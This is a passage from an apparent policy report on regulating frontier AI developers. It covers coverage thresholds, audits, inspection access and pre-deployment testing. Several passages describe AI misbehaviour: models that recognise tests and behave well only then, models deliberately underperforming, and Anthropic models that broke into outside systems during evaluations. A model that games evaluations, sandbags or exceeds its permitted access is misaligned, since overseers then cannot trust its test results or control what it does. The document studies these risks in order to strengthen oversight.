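Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording defines a covered developer as one that spent more than $1 billion on covered research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means developing or training advanced models on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at roughly human level or above. They present the $1 billion figure as an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine several tests.

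Their reasons for this trigger are mostly practical. The set of leading AI companies changes more slowly than the set of leading models, and legislators without technical training can follow it more easily. A high threshold also exempts small companies and lets the government's few experts focus on the firms that matter most.

Spending has to be counted too, however. An accountant would have to decide whether to count $3 billion of chips with a four-year life in the year of purchase or over the four years, and how to divide the salary of an engineer who works on both a new model and an existing product. These problems are more familiar than counting operations, and companies already keep the records, but "covered research" needs a definition as much as "training compute" does.

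A company might try to stay under the spending threshold by dividing itself into several firms that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Courts can hold owners responsible for a company that exists only to shield them, labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and banking law applies tests of who controls a firm. Such a split would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier. SB 53 deals with part of the problem in advance by adding affiliates' revenue together, but it does not expressly add their computation together. The RAISE Act defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which makes it harder for sister companies to avoid the law by splitting a training run between them.

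A more serious objection is that a small developer may build something dangerous. The California legislature acknowledges this in SB 53, where it finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A spending test handles this problem better than a revenue test, because a start-up can raise $2 billion from investors and train a very capable model before it has sold anything. But a spending test still misses a developer that builds an equally capable model for less money, by using a better method or by copying.

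Regulation can also protect established companies, since fixed costs such as a compliance department are a heavier burden on small competitors. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that a high enough threshold spares start-ups and so reduces the pressure towards concentration. This is convincing for most start-ups, but less so for the few that try to catch up with the largest laboratories. These firms may have to spend over $1 billion a year long before they earn it back. A threshold based on revenue would burden them less, because revenue measures a firm's ability to pay for compliance, but it could miss a dangerous developer that earns little. Spending is a better sign of what a firm may be about to build, but a threshold based on it could burden a challenger that has little revenue to pay for compliance.

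The trigger works least well if dangerous abilities spread to many developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a second set of rules for the next group of firms, which would work only while that group remained small. If it grew larger, governments might restrict who could possess or use powerful models, but this would seriously reduce personal liberty and its effect would be doubtful unless other countries did the same. They are more confident about strengthening hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure against attack, and they expect defenders to need the most advanced models for this. This is one reason they would keep the rules for the leading firms, which would be building the defenders' tools as well as the most capable systems. The reasoning is sound, but keeping those rules would not protect against the other developers.

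### The case for counting operations

Training compute has one advantage that neither revenue nor spending can match: it says something about a particular model before the model exists. For many language models, a developer can estimate it with a short formula from the European Commission's guidelines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in training. A model with 400 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.7×10^13), or 4×10^25 operations. The developer has to choose both numbers and reserve the chips before training starts. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the number of operations before the large training run, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 operations. A regulator can then ask about safety plans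 while the developer can still change them.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that governments could also track large training runs from outside the firm by following the scarce chips and energy they need, and that researchers could roughly predict a model's performance from its size and data. This kept regulation focused on a few rich companies. Caputo warns that regulating by computation would lose these advantages if progress came increasingly from reasoning at the time of use. The EU's alternative of designating individual models would suffer as well, because it works best when officials already know which few companies to watch. Caputo therefore expects the 10^25 threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests.

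Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticise the current measure, acknowledge that nobody has devised one that tracks dangerous ability more closely, and that a less familiar technical measure might be even harder to define. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise policymakers to keep the power to change both a threshold's value and what it measures.

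The AI Act requires the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold when necessary. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and national governments had urged an update to which the Commission had not committed. The published text of Article 51 still gave 10^25 in September. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them, because legislators took the power to change the definitions without new legislation out of the bill.

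SB 53 directs the department to look for definitions that let developers know early whether they are covered, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. No single measure meets all three criteria well. Compute lets developers tell earliest whether a model is covered, but outsiders can only estimate it. Revenue is the simplest measure and, for publicly listed companies, the easiest to verify, but it doesn't show what a company is training. Research spending is more closely related to the danger than revenue is, but it is harder to verify.

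### Combining the tests

Since each quantity fails in a different way, lawmakers can combine them. A law that applies only to developers who meet every test is narrower and gives them more ways to avoid it. If meeting any one test is enough, the law is broader and harder to avoid, but it also covers some firms that pose little risk.

SB 1047 would have covered only models that met both a compute test and a cost test. Its sponsors added the $100 million cost test to answer the complaint that cheaper computing would bring a growing number of ordinary models under the bill. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours, based on the Commission's figures for an H100, a widely used AI chip, running at half its maximum speed. At $2 an hour that costs $112 million, and the bill would have covered the model. At $1.50 an hour the same run costs $84 million, and the bill would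 not have covered the model, although it would be exactly as capable. The cost test would have kept the number of covered models down by exempting some that were no less dangerous.

SB 53 uses revenue only to decide who has the heavier duties, so a developer with little revenue that trains a very large model still has the lighter ones and remains visible to the state. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a law that places duties on the whole firm if it has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a cost of at least $100 million, but they warn that such combinations keep some of the drawbacks of counting operations. A law that applied to any firm above 10^26 operations or $1 billion in research spending would reduce the most important drawback, because a company that reached the frontier with many small models would still be covered if it spent enough on research.

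### Four developers compared

To show how the rules differ, this comparison uses four invented firms that all offer their models in the EU, California and New York: a large laboratory, a mid-sized firm, a small firm, and a start-up with rich investors and almost no sales. The start-up shows how a revenue test differs from a spending test. The computing costs again assume H100 chips running at half speed and costing $2 an hour.

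| | Large laboratory | Start-up | Mid-sized firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 3×10^26 operations | 2×10^26 | 5×10^25 | 10^22, to fine-tune an open-weight model that took 4×10^25 |
| Computing cost of that run | $337 million | $225 million | $56 million | $11,000 |
| Revenue last year | $4 billion | $10 million | $200 million | $3 million |
| AI research spending last year | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $2 million |

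Each trigger then gives the following result.

| Trigger | Large laboratory | Start-up | Mid-sized firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU, systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | No |
| SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE, basic duties | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE, heavier duties | Yes | No | No | No |
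| RAISE as first signed, $100 million on computing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, $1 billion on research | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The start-up's model is almost as large as the laboratory's, but the start-up does not face the heavier American duties until its sales grow. New York's earlier spending test would have covered the start-up.

The mid-sized firm has to treat its model as a systemic risk in Europe but has no duties under the two American laws. Even if a conglomerate with $50 billion in revenue bought the firm, SB 53 would not apply, because the model would still be below the law's 10^26 threshold. In Europe, the firm could argue that its model no longer matches the most advanced ones. The European Commission accepts that this standard rises over time, and would consider the model's test results and how far it exceeds the European threshold. The firm would have to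 supply the evidence and carry out its duties while the Commission decided. The firm could not argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

### Firms that modify someone else's model

None of the triggers applies to the small firm, even though it started from a model above the European threshold for systemic risk. The Commission treats a firm that modifies another's model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The small firm used 10^22 operations, which is 1/4,000 of the 4×10^25 used to train the original.

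By the formula above, computation rises in proportion to the amount of text if the number of parameters stays the same. The small firm would therefore have to train the model on almost 6 trillion tokens, a third of the original 17 trillion, before it became a provider, at a cost of about $15 million. The Commission chose a share of the original computation because the same change takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated firms unequally depending on the size of the model they started from.

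If the small firm doesn't know how much computation the original developer used and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations. In this example, that is a quarter of the threshold that would apply if the firm knew the true figure. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore bring its customers under the law sooner.

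For most models, a firm that meets the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, regulators presume that the modified version does too, and the firm has to notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to such models. The Commission says few modifications currently meet the threshold, but it expects more to do so as firms use more compute to modify models.

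SB 53 has no separate rule for developers who modify existing models. Suppose the small firm had fine-tuned an open-weight model that took 2×10^26 operations to train. The modified version would seem to be a frontier model, because the law counts the original training run. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. The small firm has used only a tiny fraction of that, so on the most natural reading it would have no duties under SB 53.

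A firm can also become a model's provider in the EU without modifying it. If the original developer has clearly excluded the European market, a firm that obtains the model elsewhere and builds it into a system for use in the EU becomes the provider in the developer's place.

Both the European test and the American definition measure how much work went into a change, which is a poor guide to its effect. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusal to help with weapons can take a tiny fraction of the original computation. The modifier could still fall under the Commission's broader standard, since systemic risk would have changed significantly, but the guidelines give no numerical indicator for detecting such a case. The original provider remains responsible for assessing the risks of its own model, but if it released the parameters openly, it cannot see what the modifier does with them.

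## Inspecting an organisation

Once a law covers a developer, officials have to decide what to require of it, and someone outside the firm has to check whether it complied. The lightest requirement is that the firm publish its own safety plan, and the strictest is that it obtain a licence before operating. Three American states and the White House have chosen requirements between these two.

| | What the largest developers are to do | Who checks | Binding? |
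|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, give staff a safe way to report dangers, send the state summaries of risks from in-house use | State officials, using what the firm and its staff tell them | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
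| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as in California, plus an independent audit every year | An auditor whom the firm hires, and the Attorney General | Yes, in stages: some duties from 1 January 2027, the framework and the audits from 1 January 2028 |
| White House Accord | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | The firm's own team, auditor and board | No |

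### From published plans to licences

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Several developers published one before any law required it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists what these documents share, including a schedule for tests and a procedure for updating the policy.

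California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* made the framework a legal duty and requires it to cover ten topics. The firm must also follow its framework, so SB 53 is more than a disclosure law, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. A materially false statement about compliance also breaks the law, unless the firm made it reasonably and in good faith. One of the ten topics is the use of outside assessors, but a firm only has to describe its approach to them and report how far they took part in assessing each new model, not let an inspector in.

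New York's law has the same central duty. Legislators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the new state office can make rules. The duties may therefore become more detailed.

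Where no inspector visits, the state depends on the firm's employees to report dangers. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates, as ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law* describes. The engrossed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has similar rules. Its special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who found a falsified test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

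An internal safety team can see more than any visiting inspector because it is there every day. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine how such a team could use the methods of professional internal auditors to watch for catastrophic risks. But the team works for the people whose product launch it may want to delay. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore don't regard internal audit alone as independent enough for outsiders to rely on.

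The White House Accord on Super Intelligence combines an internal team with an outside auditor. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted deadlines in December. By the end of 2026, each is to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

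The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish, and the state cannot fine a company that breaks its promise. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the arrangement as self-regulation, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. A company could make its promise enforceable by adding the outside audit to its Californian framework. It would then have to keep the promise until it changed the framework.

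Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift from trusting developers' reports to verifying them. The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of advanced models. Each year, the auditor must report whether the firm has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the firm's internal controls.

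None of the three states requires a licence. Illinois comes closest, because from 2027 a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the law's administrative costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement lists the firm's offices, main owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. This is registration rather than licensing because the state does not judge whether the firm is safe.

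Licensing would give inspectors much more leverage than fines do, because a regulator could stop a firm's work altogether by withdrawing its licence. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is less than 0.2% and 0.6% respectively of the annual revenue of any firm large enough to face the heavier duties. However, Goemans and colleagues point out that entry requirements may favour established companies over new ones.

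*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would instead use binding federal standards and an emergency power. Senior officials could halt a dangerous activity at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI also writes that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of advanced models on unspecified criteria. If so, developers face the delays of a licensing system without published rules to help them plan.

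### What an inspector needs to see

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will not use a new model in-house until the safety team has tested whether the model can break into computer networks. An inspector wants to know whether the developer kept this promise for its latest model.

The inspector starts with unredacted copies of three documents: the test report, the record of the decision to begin using the model, and the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Illinois gives auditors unredacted versions of everything the firm publishes under the act, and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The firm may make auditors read the papers on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but make it harder to check one document against another, and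 someone could have written all of the documents after the event.

The inspector has to talk to the staff who ran the tests and to those who were waiting for the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend interviewing people across the safety, security, policy and product teams to compare how the firm makes decisions in practice with its written policy. Employees usually owe their employer confidentiality, so they need to know in advance what they may say. In 2026 METR signed an agreement to investigate incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic states that the agreement allows its employees to share confidential information with METR.

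People forget, and some have reasons to misremember, so the inspector compares their accounts with logs. If the logs show that engineers first used the model on Monday and the test began on Wednesday, the firm broke its promise. The inspector also needs access to records beyond those the firm considers relevant. METR's access includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which lets it search for similar behaviour that nobody has reported. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic also found a set that its own search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident.

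A log can show that a test took place, but the test may have been poor, so the inspector needs access to the model to repeat some of the firm's tests and run new ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to switch off the model's safeguards to see what could happen if they failed. Auditors should also look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and confirm that the model they received is the one in use. The firm should not be able to watch these tests, or it could prepare its next model for them. Fortune (2026) notes that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models with systemic risk should give external evaluators free access for testing.

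Computing records can also reveal a model that the firm has not mentioned. Suppose the firm has 100,000 H100 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records account for 50 million. If 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, the remaining 22 million would be enough for about 4×10^25 operations, four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The chips may have been idle, but the inspector now knows to ask about those hours. Brundage and colleagues warn that such accounting is technically difficult, and that in less thorough audits the auditor will probably have to take the firm's word about its computing.

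Finally, the inspector needs a right to publish, since managers can ignore a critical report that nobody else reads. In Illinois, the lead auditor signs the report, but the firm publishes it within 30 days of receiving it. The firm may first remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. It may make the same redactions in the copy it gives state officials. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and send the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

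A firm may also refuse access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a firm does not adequately justify its refusal, in line with standards for financial audits. For example, if a developer would not release its computing records, the auditor would report that it could not rule out a hidden model, and readers would treat that as a warning.

### When staff talk to an outside evaluator

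An employee who misjudges what they may tell an outside evaluator can lose their job. Suppose a developer dismisses a safety researcher who discussed an unreleased model with one. The company says that an internal investigation found the researcher had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the researcher's views on safety did not affect the decision.

The researcher replies that talking to the evaluator was part of the job, and that the company is punishing criticism. Whoever is right, colleagues who hear of the dismissal may become less willing to raise concerns.

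Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders cannot judge them without seeing the policies, the messages and the findings of the investigation. An inspector with access to the company could compare these documents and check whether it had treated similar breaches in other departments the same way.

Whistleblower laws may not help in such a case. The Illinois text protects disclosures to state and federal authorities, to the employee's superiors and to certain colleagues with the power to investigate, but it does not list outside evaluators. Written permission like that which Anthropic gave its staff for METR's investigation fills this gap, because employees then know which conversations the firm allows.

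### How much an audit can prove

Few auditors get all the access described above, so readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. They also give cost estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The model's answers under various settings, some internal papers, a few key staff | Gaps between paperwork and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
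| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, computing records, staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, all relevant staff, and internal messages about safety and security | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
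| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of cheating |

The most important difference is between levels 2 and 3. At the lower levels, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but assumes that the firm is not actively deceiving it. An auditor can expect to detect most concealment only from level 3 upwards. Level 4 is for readers who trust the firm so little that they want the kind of proof states demand in arms control.

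Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 the best existing practice and expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-year. They were unsure whether level 3 would be possible even in 2027. Several contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI and could gain from a market in audits. The price is still modest, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue for any developer above the $500 million threshold.

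METR's investigation at Anthropic falls somewhere between the two lower levels. The initial period of eight weeks is short, but METR's access to staff and transcripts resembles level 2. Both sides must agree to any extension, so Anthropic could let the work end after eight weeks, although it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR is examining particular incidents, so a favourable report would not cover the rest of the company.

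The Illinois act does not specify a level. It does not list interviews, logs, computing records or access to the model among the auditor's rights, so an auditor would have to argue that each was "reasonably necessary". It also refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which are only beginning to emerge for advanced AI. A firm might therefore comply whether it buys a thorough audit or only a review of its paperwork.

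The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's result and bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. Brundage and colleagues consider such rules necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. In other fields, auditors' independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An audit firm that worked only for six equally large AI developers would get almost 17% of its fees from each.

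ARI does not think there is a healthy market of independent auditors yet, so it would start with government examiners. These would include a permanent team, like the one the Federal Reserve uses for the largest banks, to examine developers' safety practices. If enough good private auditors emerged later, each developer would have two auditors for each type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. This would reduce the developer's influence, but the government would first have to recruit scarce experts.

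### How inspections go wrong

An honest, thorough inspection can still prove little if the firm wrote the standard. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI before founding an institute that promotes independent audits, told Fortune in January 2026 that AI companies "kind of write their own rules". For example, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both SB 53 and the EU's code. The framework says that OpenAI "may solicit" the views of outside experts, so an auditor would have to find the company compliant even if it consulted none. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the company decides what is acceptable.

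An inspector can spot this problem in the wording, especially where a promise contains "may" or "as appropriate" and no number or deadline. ARI distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its framework and checking whether the framework is good enough. Illinois's audits check compliance with the act, which does not set a minimum level of safety for the framework. ARI would let accredited private auditors take over some compliance checks, but the government would always judge whether a framework is good enough.

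Compliance can also turn into paperwork, where every form is signed but none affects what the firm does. Goemans and colleagues see this danger in organisation-level rules generally. Signs of this include a review committee that has never delayed a launch and approvals dated after the decisions they were supposed to precede. Repeating a sample of the firm's tests is a better check than reading more forms, because a repeat is unlikely to match an invented or careless result.

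A firm can also change its promises. SB 53 lets a large developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose the framework requires two weeks of testing and a launch is running late. The firm could cut the period to one week on 1 March, launch the model on 8 March and publish the change on 31 March. On a natural reading of the law, it would have followed its framework throughout. Inspectors can detect this by comparing successive versions with launch dates. OpenAI promises to publish a log of material changes and present them to a board committee, which makes the comparison easier but does not stop the company from lowering a standard. To prevent this, ARI proposes a federal minimum and a rule that later revisions may never reduce the margin of safety.

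Work may also pass to a partner that the inspector does not visit. All four incidents in METR's investigation happened during evaluations that the same outside company had built for Anthropic. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without certain safeguards. To look for such partners, an inspector can ask for a list of every outside firm that handles an unreleased model or builds its tests. The Illinois audit must cover the developer's internal controls over its contractors, but the text gives the auditor no express right to enter a contractor's premises, so the developer's contracts with its partners would have to provide it.

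### What lies within an inspector's reach

Still, some dangers are visible only from inside the firm. Testing a model, for example, won't show which employees could copy it. OpenAI's framework lists controls such as encrypting the model's parameters, requiring more than one person to approve access, screening staff and monitoring for unusual activity. An inspector can test such controls by having an employee attempt an unauthorised copy under supervision and checking whether the system blocks it and security staff notice. The inspector can also use this access to examine how the firm would detect sabotage by someone with legitimate permissions.

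Inspectors can also look at models that the firm uses but has not released. No customer can report a problem with such a model, and the summaries California receives come from the developer. OpenAI's framework covers such models only "in some cases", in connection with the risk that they circumvent oversight. ARI would apply its standards in full to in-house use, citing evidence that models can reach dangerous levels of ability before they are released. It would also require confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated the developer's own research, since this automation could make progress too fast for the normal inspection cycle.

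Inspecting the developer is much less effective for overseeing open-weight models. Inspectors can learn how the developer decided to release the parameters and what it tested beforehand, but the inspection does not cover the people who then download and modify the model.

Inspectors also work too slowly to control individual actions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. They propose that conclusions lapse when an important assumption no longer holds, and that automated monitoring cover whatever changes fastest. This would keep the audit up to date, but it would not show whether a particular bank account belonged to a timber supplier. The furniture maker's agent makes 4,800 payments between annual audits, and the €48,000 transfer could go through the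 day after an auditor found no problems at either the furniture maker or the model's developer.

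## Testing a system before it is used

An inspector can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but whether those tests were adequate depends on the system and its intended use. A system-level review examines both before anyone relies on the system. Reviewers write down the intended use and the threat, then test what the system can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. They use the results to argue whether the system is safe enough for that use. Someone then decides whether to approve it and specifies what would reopen the decision.

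### The use and the threat

The furniture maker's purchasing agent is meant to pay invoices that match an order. The threat is a forger who has read the company's e-mail and knows its order numbers but can't get into its computers. Once the use and the threat are written down, staff know which forgeries to try. An agent that rejects 98% of clumsy fakes may still pay one that copies the timber supplier's letterhead.

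Goemans and colleagues observe that the most a frontier model could ever do is increasingly hard to measure, so developers instead ask what an attacker with given resources could get it to do in a given time. The test for a student with a subscription and a free weekend must differ from the test for an intelligence agency with its own engineers and a year to work. Reviewers can answer this narrower question, but only for the attackers they have thought of.

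### What the system can do

Reviewers learn little from an ability test unless the testers try about as hard as an attacker would. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a certain program in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the model can't do it, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. Tools matter too, because a model that only answers questions about code may do far worse than the same model with a debugger. A successful test proves that the model has the ability, but if the test fails, other testers with better tools or a larger budget might still succeed.

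Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model that in testing reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. "With the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A test without those tools could have produced a lower rating. OpenAI could still release Astra, but the rating required it to add stronger safeguards.

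### How the system tends to behave

Behaviour tests look at what a system does when nobody has asked it to do harm, which may differ from what it is able to do. A purchasing agent, for example, may be able to empty the bank account but never try. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), where alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend, lists fixed sets of test cases for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Models often recognise fixed test cases, however. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass, and its developer will learn nothing about how it treats customers.

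OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to predict how often a new model will behave undesirably after release. The company takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes the older model's reply and has the new model write its own. It then uses the share of undesirable replies as its prediction. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, researchers recorded their predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in advance, so nobody could adjust them afterwards. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and several models.

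The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 7 or 15, though the worst errors could be roughly ten times larger. When the rate of a behaviour changed substantially from one model to the next, the method predicted the change better than the difficult test questions OpenAI had been using for launch decisions. It also largely removed the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of the cases in traditional test sets.

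Agents are harder to replay because the files and websites they worked on have changed since, and repeating an action could do damage. OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When that model could consult the original code and a record of earlier tool responses, its imitations fooled a detector 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these, the figure was 11.6%.

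OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations. To test for rare and severe dangers, testers still have to construct the dangerous situations themselves. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had.

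Outside testers are at a disadvantage here because they lack the developer's records. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with a public collection of conversations, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The less accurate estimate could still help show which of two models behaves better, but an evaluator judging a single model against a limit would want the developer's records.

### Rules taught to the model

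Developers also try to produce good behaviour by training a model on written rules. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

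A code like this works differently from a permission in software. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers that follow the code more likely, but no part of the finished model looks up the rule and blocks an answer that breaks it. The result is a tendency to follow the code, which may be strong in situations that resemble the training and weaker in others. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models retained instructions less well during long tasks, and that further training improved this. An agent trained not to pay new accounts will usually refuse to do so, whereas if the furniture maker's bank accepts only accounts on file, a payment to a new account fails however persuasive the invoice is.

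Publishing the code is not evidence that a model follows it, but a reviewer can still use it as a list of things to test. To test the rule on failing a task, the reviewer gives the model jobs it can finish only by breaking a restriction and counts how often it stops. To test the rule on shutdown, someone halts the model when it has nearly completed its work. In harder cases, where two rules conflict, the reviewer can use Microsoft's ranking to determine which answer is right.

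### Safeguards and the safety case

Other safeguards are outside the model, such as a classifier (an automatic filter) that blocks requests for help with a weapon. Testers attack these safeguards as an opponent would, and they should report how many attempts they needed to get through, as well as the share that succeeded. A filter that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attempts. A second filter can make this much less likely, but it adds little if the same trick defeats both.

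The safety case then links the evidence to a claim. Suppose the furniture maker's finance director will accept one successful forgery in ten years, and the company expects 12 forged invoices a year. Staff try 300 forgeries on the agent and it pays none. By a common statistical rule, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here is 1%. At that rate, 12 forgeries a year would cause 0.12 losses a year, or about one every eight years, which is more than the director will accept. If the agent had paid none in 360 trials, the evidence would be enough to support the claim.

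A reader of this safety case should question its weakest assumption, that the staff's forgeries resemble the real ones. A forger who finds a phrase that works every time will get through, however well the agent did on average in the trials. The company would do better to hold payments to new accounts than to run another thousand trials, because the hold doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

Safety cases for frontier models are much less developed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, but the company calls these an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power,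 since each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity. This is a fair description of the problem, because nobody can list everything a new frontier model might do in the way the furniture maker can list the ways to forge an invoice.

It also matters who writes the case and who challenges it. OpenAI produces one report on a model's dangerous abilities and another on its safeguards, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reads both before judging the remaining risk. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that are to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement has protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. It gives the company's arguments some independent review, though OpenAI chose the reviewers.

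### A decision at each stage

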